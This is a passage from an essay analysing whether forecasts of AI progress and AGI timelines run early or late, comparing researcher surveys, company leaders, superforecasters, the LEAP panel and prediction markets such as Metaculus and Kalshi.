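The median for high-level machine intelligence barely moved for six years, then fell by 13 years in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, also found a median of 2060 in late 2019. Among the 2016 respondents it surveyed again, the median had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small enough for chance to explain the change. The 2023 survey invited researchers from more venues, but this did not cause the drop, since those from the two original conferences gave much the same dates as everyone else. Respondents as a group seem instead not to have followed progress closely until a product made it obvious.

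Slow publication also adds a late bias. AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 but still described the results as forthcoming at the end of October 2025. When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the latest survey they could cite had polled researchers in October 2023. If researchers are moving their dates earlier, a median that old will be later than their current estimates.

### Who becomes an AI researcher, and who replies

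People who expect little from AI are less likely to spend a career on it, so AI researchers probably give earlier dates than equally well-informed people who chose other careers. Sarma and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of surveys. The effect should be strongest among people who work on general intelligence, which is consistent with a survey of 170 people that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. The median answer was 2040, and *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) notes that the groups working on general intelligence gave the earliest dates. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that 72 of the 170 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and that this group had been the most willing to reply. Only 29 of the 170 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

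Grace and colleagues avoid most of Walsh's objection because they wrote to every author they could find. Only 7.6% of their respondents had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so people with a strong interest in the question cannot have dominated the result. The objection still applies in part because everyone in the sample had chosen to work in AI.

Forecasters who give earlier dates than other people may still give dates that are too late. Todd (2026) reviewed recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that AI experts expected too little progress, and that superforecasters and the public, who had mostly not chosen AI as a career, expected even less. Choosing AI as a career may well have made the experts' dates earlier, and in this case that made them more accurate. People close to the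 field also do not always err early. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, and most of them correctly thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away.

Bias can also come from who replies. Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least a thousand citations replied at 69% of the average rate. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with the dates people gave, so their effect on the median is probably small.

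Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, and they replied to the survey at 84% of the average rate. AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased sample would have given an earlier date, but the correction is small. About 39% of the respondents who answered the question and gave a region had studied in Asia, so their share of an unbiased sample would be about 46%. Those seven extra percentage points would make the average date less than a year earlier.

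Researchers who work on AI risk are probably keener than others to take part in the surveys, but AI Impacts thinks they are too few to matter much. In 2024, twelve non-respondents explained why they had declined, and two said one reason was that they disliked the likely consequences of such research. The absence of people who refuse on principle could push the median either way, and twelve replies are too few to show which.

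### Incentives and expertise

Researchers have a reason to say that AI is close if they want funding, and that it is far off if they worry about their reputations. These motives apply only when other people can tell who made a forecast. Grace and colleagues promised respondents anonymity, so neither motive should affect the survey answers much, unless researchers have come to believe what they usually say in public.

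Forecasters do risk their reputations outside surveys. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would soon do mathematics at the highest level. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" at the time, but Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who got this right. A university researcher without Schmidt's wealth might well have kept quiet. Fear of such criticism could plausibly make academics' public forecasts err late, but I know of no measurement of how much.

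Limited expertise is a more plausible source of late bias in the survey itself. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers advice organisation, points out that someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, without being good at judging trends across the field. Lack of practice in forecasting would mostly add random error, but people also tend to extend exponential trends in a straight line, which gives dates that are too late. Todd admits to a version of this mistake in forecasting benchmark scores. He had not fully appreciated that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

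Grace and colleagues collected some indirect evidence on this. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated that rate linearly and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years. The same survey's forecasts were 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and 93 years for full automation of labor. The 19-year estimate is probably too long, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

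Machines that can do every task should arrive later than human-level performance in a typical area, so the difference between 19 and 24 years doesn't suggest a mistake. The 93-year figure is much harder to reconcile with what researchers reported about their own work.

### The surveys' record on milestones

Besides the long-range questions, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 specific tasks. One was to write simple Python code, such as a sorting program, from a specification and a few examples. 80,000 Hours reports that respondents in 2022 expected this around 2027. Respondents in 2023 expected it in 2025, but AI could arguably do it by 2023 and definitely could by 2024. The 2022 forecast was therefore about three years too late, even though it looked only five years ahead.

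The largest known forecasting error concerns mathematics. The task was to solve one problem from a given list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In 2023, this was one of only six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than a thousand researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054.

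Todd reports that in September 2026 AI appears to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The researchers had expected a wait of about 29 years, but the apparent solution came in less than two. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The exact wording of the milestone makes little difference to this 28-year error. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could accomplish it within a year if it chose to, so the milestone may have come some months before the proof. They also require the system to work without further human input, which could make the date slightly later if mathematicians guided the system.

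The miss is strong evidence of late bias on intellectual work but weak evidence about the 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence, so it doesn't justify subtracting 28 years from every date in the survey. High-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. Respondents also put wiring a house among the six slowest tasks, and a proof about fluids is little evidence of when a robot will do that.

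It is also too soon to detect many early errors in the recent surveys. In 2023 the median dates for 33 of the 39 tasks fell within the next ten years, so some forecasts that were too early will not be proven wrong until the early 2030s. Until then, scoring only the milestones that have happened will make the forecasts look more biased toward late dates than they are.

The 2016 survey is old enough for a fairer test, and at first sight its dates seem too early rather than too late. Of the 18 tasks included both in 2016 and in the later rounds, 15 had moved to later dates. But part of this shift may come from the method. Grace and colleagues kept every task in the survey, even if AI could already do it, and asked how many years away it was. The gamma curve starts at the date of the survey, so it cannot place a task in the past. If AI mastered a task in 2020 and respondents had not noticed,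 their 2023 answers would still give a date after 2023, which could easily be later than the date from 2016.

This explanation does not work for whole occupations, since nobody thinks machines have already replaced surgeons. The forecast dates for replacing surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople moved later after 2016, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Together with the mathematics result, this suggests that researchers' forecasts of automation have been too early for physical work and work with customers, and too late for intellectual work.

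One famous forecast that set too early a date also concerned an occupation. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, grades as wrong the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so he could have been wrong about the occupation even if he was right about how well AI would read scans.

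### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies forecast in public, and an early date can help them raise money, recruit staff and attract attention. These incentives are much stronger than those of anonymous survey respondents. Company heads are also an extreme case of career selection, since few people would stake a company on something they thought was 50 years away. Both factors should bias their forecasts early. But they see unreleased models months before outsiders do, which should protect them from the late errors that come from judging progress by products already on sale.

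Todd found that, in the 18 months before October 2026, company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early, though only slightly. By his rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, scores several forecasts individually. The table adds one verdict from AI Forecast Ledger and some forecasts whose deadlines have not passed.

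| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false (Taylor) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False (Taylor) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed (AI Forecast Ledger) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
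| Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI probably developed | January 2029 | Not yet due |

Some of these verdicts depend on how a loosely worded forecast is interpreted. Taylor judged Amodei's forecast false "in the relevant sense" and did not accept lines of code as a relevant measure. She found Musk's hard to grade because AI was far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Altman's could be true or false depending on how many agents it requires and how much work they must do. Researchers answering a survey at least had a written definition to work from.

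Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 in her collection had expected too much, which seems to contradict Todd's finding that nearly everyone expected too little. They probably differ because they counted different people's forecasts. Taylor collected notable predictions about the near future, and she warns that people who make such predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive results. Todd's other groups were mostly people answering a set list of questions, whether or not their views were striking. Anyone who judges "AI experts" by the predictions that reach the news will therefore see forecasts more biased toward early dates than a survey of the same experts would show.

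Counting hits and misses also hides how far off each forecast was. In 2024 the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marks this as false, but the apparent solution came only about nine months after McLau's deadline. The median researcher's date in the December 2024 survey was about 28 years too late, so someone who planned around McLau's forecast would have been far better prepared than someone who relied on the survey.

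Todd's rule covers forecasts a few months ahead, and it is unclear how to extend it to AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders at the start of 2025 expected AGI in two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. If their forecasts are usually up to a year too early, regardless of how far ahead they look, the corrected range is 2027 to 2031. If the error instead grows in proportion to the forecast length, so that six months can become 18 months and five years can become 15 years, the corrected range is 2027 to 2040.

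Musk's forecasts suggest a third possibility, that a forecaster keeps the event about a year away as time passes. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by 2025. In 2025 he said superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". The early bias of such a forecaster depends on how long ago he started making these forecasts, so it cannot be worked out from how far ahead he places the event.

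## Superforecasters, expert panels and base rates

Researchers and company leaders mostly forecast from what they know about AI. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If a volcano has erupted about once a century, a forecaster who knows no geology can put the chance of an eruption next year at about 1%. This approach has done well on political and economic questions. On AI, the forecasters who favour it have mostly predicted advances later than they happened, though base rates are only part of the reason.

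### From a base rate to a date

Nobody can count how often AGI has arrived, because it never has. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, got around this by treating each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced AGI and failed. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and who has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. What should that person have expected in 2021? (By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money.)

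The textbook method is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. With 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and about a 20% chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036. But it also gives the first trial a 50% chance, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson kept the rule's structure but used a much lower probability for the first trial.

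If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n), at his usual setting for how strongly failures count. With N = 300 and 64 failures, it is 1/364 for 2021. The chance that all 16 years to 2036 fail is then

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

which leaves 4.2% for AGI by the end of 2036.

The 64 failures only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, so most of the scepticism comes from the 1/300. Davidson chose that figure by looking at several loosely comparable groups of events. He listed 11 successful research efforts in science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. He considered all of these comparisons fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a chance of between 1.5% and 8.9% by 2036.

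The same formula gives a median date of 2383, because the chance of still not having AGI, counted from the end of 2020, falls to one half after 363 years. Each further year without AGI moves the median two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the model has counted another failure. By the end of 2026 the median would be 2395. The model counts only whether AGI arrived in a given year, so 2026, when AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, has the same effect on the forecast as 1974.

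Davidson knowingly left out evidence about how close AGI was and how fast it was approaching, and he offered the result as a starting point to update. Suppose someone thinks that the AI of 2026 is ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by ten raises the probability from 4.2% to about 30%. The late bias comes from skipping this update or making it too small.

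Leaving out evidence can make a forecast too early or too late, depending on what the evidence would have shown. In 2021 Davidson thought his framework's near-term probabilities were too high, because it could not take into account that the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. Since then the evidence has mostly shown fast progress, so leaving it out tends to make a forecast too late.

Some other choices also give earlier dates. Davidson also counted trials by growth in total AI research or in the computation used, instead of by calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials fit into the years before 2036, and his central estimate rose from 4% to 8% using research and 15% using computation. Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and using a high first-trial probability raised the computation-based estimate to 28%. His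 final blend of estimates gave 8% by 2036 but only 20% by 2100.

Epoch AI compared this model with others and found the same pattern. The three models based on broad historical patterns all had medians after 2100, one of them after 3000. Cotra's computation-based model had a much earlier median.

### How a superforecaster uses them

Working forecasters adjust their base rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that would be in self-driving cars. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and Mayland assumed it would roughly double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland thought the experts gave too little weight to regulation and manufacturing. His base rate was a growth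 rate, so it at least allowed for progress.

The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Mayland noted that the seven problems had been around for about a century on average and that mathematicians had solved one. That is one solution in 700 problem-years, or roughly a 4% chance that at least one of the remaining six would be solved in any five-year period. He forecast 40% by 2030, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one. Other superforecasters and experts had median forecasts of about 20%. All of them were far above the base rate, but most were still too low.

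Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, and that forecast will probably be right. The question requires the solution to be recognised by the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 cannot count before September 2028. Anyone who read the 2% as a forecast of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

### The 2022 tournament

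The first large set of superforecasts about advanced AI came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI or other risks. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

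For distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully about questions that won't resolve for decades, but it cannot correct an error the whole group shares. The spread of superforecasters' estimates of the date of advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts rose by 35%.

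The target was a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from 100 hours of play.

| Group | Median date for advanced AI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

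Only nine AI experts answered, so their median could easily have been different. The superforecasters gave 2060, the same year that AI researchers gave in the 2022 survey for high-level machine intelligence, which is a much harder target.

The forecasts also depended heavily on how the organisers asked the question. Superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey without incentives, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. The second definition may be stricter, but the gap is still a reason to put little weight on any one of these forecasts.

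The superforecasters' dates were late partly because they expected slow growth in the inputs to AI progress. Hadshar compares their estimates with Epoch AI's in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. AI budgets were already growing much faster than the superforecasters expected. They also expected algorithms to become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, compared with Epoch AI's 1.6 to 4.5. Putting the superforecasters' estimates into Cotra's model moved its median from about 2050 to about 2080.

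### What happened to the near-term questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
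| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four outcomes as independent, superforecasters gave all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. The outcomes were not independent, because the same improvements in language models drove all of them. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four could be no higher than the lowest of the four individual probabilities, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Both groups' forecasts were clearly too late, and the superforecasters' were later.

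But the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So superforecasters don't underestimate progress in every technology.

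The climate result also makes the AI experts' accuracy less impressive. Experts in both fields expected more change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate. We would expect this pattern if people who foresee large changes in a field are more likely to choose a career in it, and AI happened to be the field where large changes came. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

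### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began asking a fixed panel, known as LEAP, about AI every month. The panel has 60 superforecasters and 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public.

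In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts also expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%. Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', but they expected slightly less progress on most questions. The computer scientists' forecasts did not differ systematically from the economists'.

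Todd, a member of the panel, compared many of its forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The table adds some of the institute's own figures and gives each error as a length of time. This conversion works for record scores because they can only rise, so someone whose median for the end of 2030 is 75% thinks AI is as likely as not to reach 75% by then.

| Measure | Who | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
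|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | At least 4 years late |
| FrontierMath | Public | 50% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | At least 4 years late |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025 | At least 1 year late |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Experts | 33% by end of 2030 | 33% around end of 2025 | About 5 years late |
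| 80% time horizon | Public | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | At least 7 months late |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months late |

The 80% time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Experts had expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters had expected 3.5 hours. In May the record was already within half an hour of both forecasts.

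The programming result is somewhat less reliable than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five of them. Todd puts the figure at 53% for the end of that year. By either figure, AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast almost as soon as they made it.

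These forecasts support Todd's finding that AI experts did better than the public. But the gap between experts and superforecasters is small in LEAP, and the strongest evidence for such a gap comes from the 2022 tournament.

As with the researcher surveys, some forecasts may turn out to be too early, but their dates have not yet passed. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may well prove too high, and the experts' forecast that self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030 could still prove too high or too low. A five-year error on FrontierMath would be hard to offset, but the table probably exaggerates how often these forecasters predict events too late.

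Their forecasts of economic effects have done better. Most panelists correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. They expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

### Why the forecasts were late

Superforecasters are generalists, so unfamiliarity with AI may explain their errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* helps test this because it covers 421 people who followed the field closely. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Around the start of 2025, they forecast the best scores AI would achieve that year on five benchmarks.

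They did well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research. Their forecasts were too low for computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62%, 82%), and too high for a widely used programming benchmark (88%, 80.9%). These forecasts show little sign of a late bias compared with those from the tournament or LEAP.

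But the two groups had different tasks. The survey's respondents were forecasting one year ahead, and its organisers had updated the reference scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. LEAP's experts were often forecasting five years ahead. Many of them also worked in AI, but that didn't prevent their errors. Knowing a benchmark's recent trend seems to help more than working in the field.

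Even the enthusiasts expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of only $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of the miss, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Unfamiliarity with AI can hardly explain this error among enthusiasts.

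The forecasts were late partly because progress was unusually fast. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was a reasonable hedge. Fast progress is a weaker excuse for the 2022 spending forecasts, which were far below growth rates that AI companies had already reached.

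The choice of base rate explains some of the rest. In the tournament, some teams argued for late dates on the grounds that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed and that people impressed by recent progress were ignoring the longer history. Forecasters could have used the existing trend as their base rate. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued the trend, and the group median showed no clear advantage over it either. Many of those questions concerned things that barely change, which favours simple rules.

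A comparison of two groups of skilled forecasters suggests the same thing. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2043 for AI that could pass a demanding Turing test, while the tournament's superforecasters had given 2060. Epoch AI reports that Samotsvety had moved to much earlier dates within months, and that much of the change seemed to come from a shift away from models built on historical base rates. The 17-year gap can't be attributed entirely to method, because the two groups' targets differed and Samotsvety updated its forecast in January 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT.

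### The case for superforecasters

The best argument for trusting superforecasters is that their skill persists. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that people who excelled in one year of geopolitical forecasting continued to excel in later years, which luck would not produce. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of the educated public. The climate questions also show why someone should check the experts' enthusiasm.

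Superforecasters' skill may not carry over to AI. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence for it on technical subjects, on forecasts decades ahead or on events unlike anything in the past, and forecasting a date for transformative AI involves all three. Superforecasters also improve through feedback, which they can't get from a question about 2060.

We also can't find the right long-range view by asking the most accurate short-range forecasters. In the tournament, the institute found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk by 2100. In the 2025 survey of AI enthusiasts, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did about as well on the year's questions as people who expected it sooner.

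### The revisions of 2026

Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether they learn from their errors. Sarma and colleagues think this design may help separate real updating from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the first repeated question, from a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

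Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely changed. Most individuals also changed little, though 15% of participants rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one.

The same survey asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave a median of 2050 and superforecasters 2047. The superforecasters' forecast was therefore three years earlier than the experts', whereas in 2022 it had been 14 years later, although the question and most of the experts had changed.

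Both medians assume that the panel will agree before 2100, but the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the year by which agreement is as likely as not moves later, to around 2057. That is when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, roughly halfway between the experts' median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. The forecasts are also for when panelists agree that AGI exists, which may be some years after it does. The gap between a company leader who expects the capability in 2030 and a LEAP expert who says 2050 is therefore somewhat smaller than it looks.

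Questions about what a panel will think can also confuse the people who run the panel. In 2025 LEAP asked participants to predict what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. If participants all expect 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", they don't necessarily see a 23% chance of rapid progress, since they might all be certain that a minority will choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a critic explained the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

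The 2026 revisions had not removed the near-term bias. When the survey opened, the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the record had doubled in under three weeks. Time horizons jump when new models are released, so one early jump need not mean a faster trend. But even after a year of surprises, the forecasters had again made little allowance for another.

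The direction of the bias is less certain for AGI. Sarma and colleagues mention a historical habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away, and from 2026 both 2047 and 2050 fall inside that range. That might be a coincidence, or the panel might still be giving the customary answer. We can't use the errors on benchmarks to work out how many years to subtract, because AGI as LEAP defines it depends on the office occupation where AI progress is slowest, and no question resolved so far tests that.

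## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

People decide for themselves whether to forecast on prediction markets and forecasting platforms, whereas the organisers of the 2022 tournament and of LEAP chose their forecasters. Participants can also change their forecasts at any time, so the figures do not go years out of date as those from the researcher surveys do. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecast dates often move soon after a major model release.

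### Prices and scores

Kalshi, an American exchange, offers contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 64 cents, someone who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects to gain 16 cents by buying it. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can pay 36 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, and expect to gain 14 cents. Trading moves the price until the two sides balance, so people usually read a price of 64 cents as a 64% chance.

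Metaculus members forecast without betting. They enter a probability, or spread probability over a range of dates, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. Members earn scores when questions resolve, so the scoring rule has to reward them for giving their real beliefs. Under one simple rule, a forecaster who states probability q scores ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7.

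Manifold is a hybrid, where people trade as they do on Kalshi but with play money.

### The current dates

Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI, each with more than 1,800 forecasters. Kalshi's broadest contract is on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that carries the contract, gives its rules and prices in *When will any company achieve AGI?* Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to come before 2036 as after.

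| Event | Platform | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | Median September 2027, middle half from September 2026 to November 2029 | After mid-May 2026 |
| General AI | Metaculus | Median November 2030, middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 | After mid-May 2026 |
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | June 2026 |
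| AGI | Manifold | About 50% by 2036 | Around the end of 2025 |

The Metaculus median date for general AI has moved both earlier and later. It was about 2070 in 2020 and, according to 80,000 Hours, 2031 in December 2024. It then moved later, to about 2033 in early 2026, before moving earlier again, to 2030.

### Resolution criteria

On Metaculus, general AI means a single software system that meets four criteria. It has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to identify it as a machine. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting AGI*, it also has to assemble a model car, do well on the MMLU exam questions and solve programming problems from the APPS benchmark.

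80,000 Hours thinks this definition is both too strict and too lax. It's too strict because robotics lags behind other AI, so an AI that could do most remote jobs might still fail to build the car. It's too lax because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Kalshi's contract resolves to "yes" if a company officially states that it has achieved AGI. Terms like "near-AGI" or "AGI-level" don't count, but nobody has to test the claim. For a similar contract about OpenAI, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* names OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome. These prices are therefore partly forecasts of what companies will announce. A company could announce AGI years before most researchers would agree, or build it without calling it AGI.

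Narrow criteria like these probably make market dates earlier than survey dates, as Sarma and colleagues argue, but the gap is large. LEAP's medians for AGI, 2047 and 2050, are 16 to 19 years later than the Metaculus date.

The criteria probably account for only a few of those years. *Forecasting AGI* quotes a Manifold question that defines AGI much more broadly, as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, and suggests that the definitions may explain why Manifold and Metaculus disagree. Manifold's date of 2036 was only about three years later than the Metaculus date at the time, though it may not rest on a definition like that one. Both sites attract people who follow AI, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the definition.

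The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. Hadshar notes that the tournament's criteria for advanced AI were weaker than Metaculus's criteria for general AI. If criteria explained most of the differences, the superforecasters in the tournament should have given an earlier date than Metaculus did, but they gave 2060. The weaker criteria cannot explain any of this gap, though some of it is because the superforecasters gave their forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

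Some Metaculus members may be forecasting a broader event than the written criteria for general AI describe. Members expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be around January 2030, ten months before their median for general AI. Medians do not add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, but it is hard to see how a superintelligence could fail to meet the criteria for general AI, except perhaps the requirement to assemble a model car. Members also expect that five years after AGI only about 40% of the US population covered by employment statistics will have jobs, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Only 28 people made that forecast, but it is a large drop to expect from a system that need only pass two benchmarks, a conversation test and a model-building exercise.

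Perhaps three to six years of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP come from differences in what they forecast, not from early bias. Most of the remaining gap is a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and LEAP's record on benchmarks gives no reason to assume that Metaculus is the one that is wrong.

### Locked-up capital

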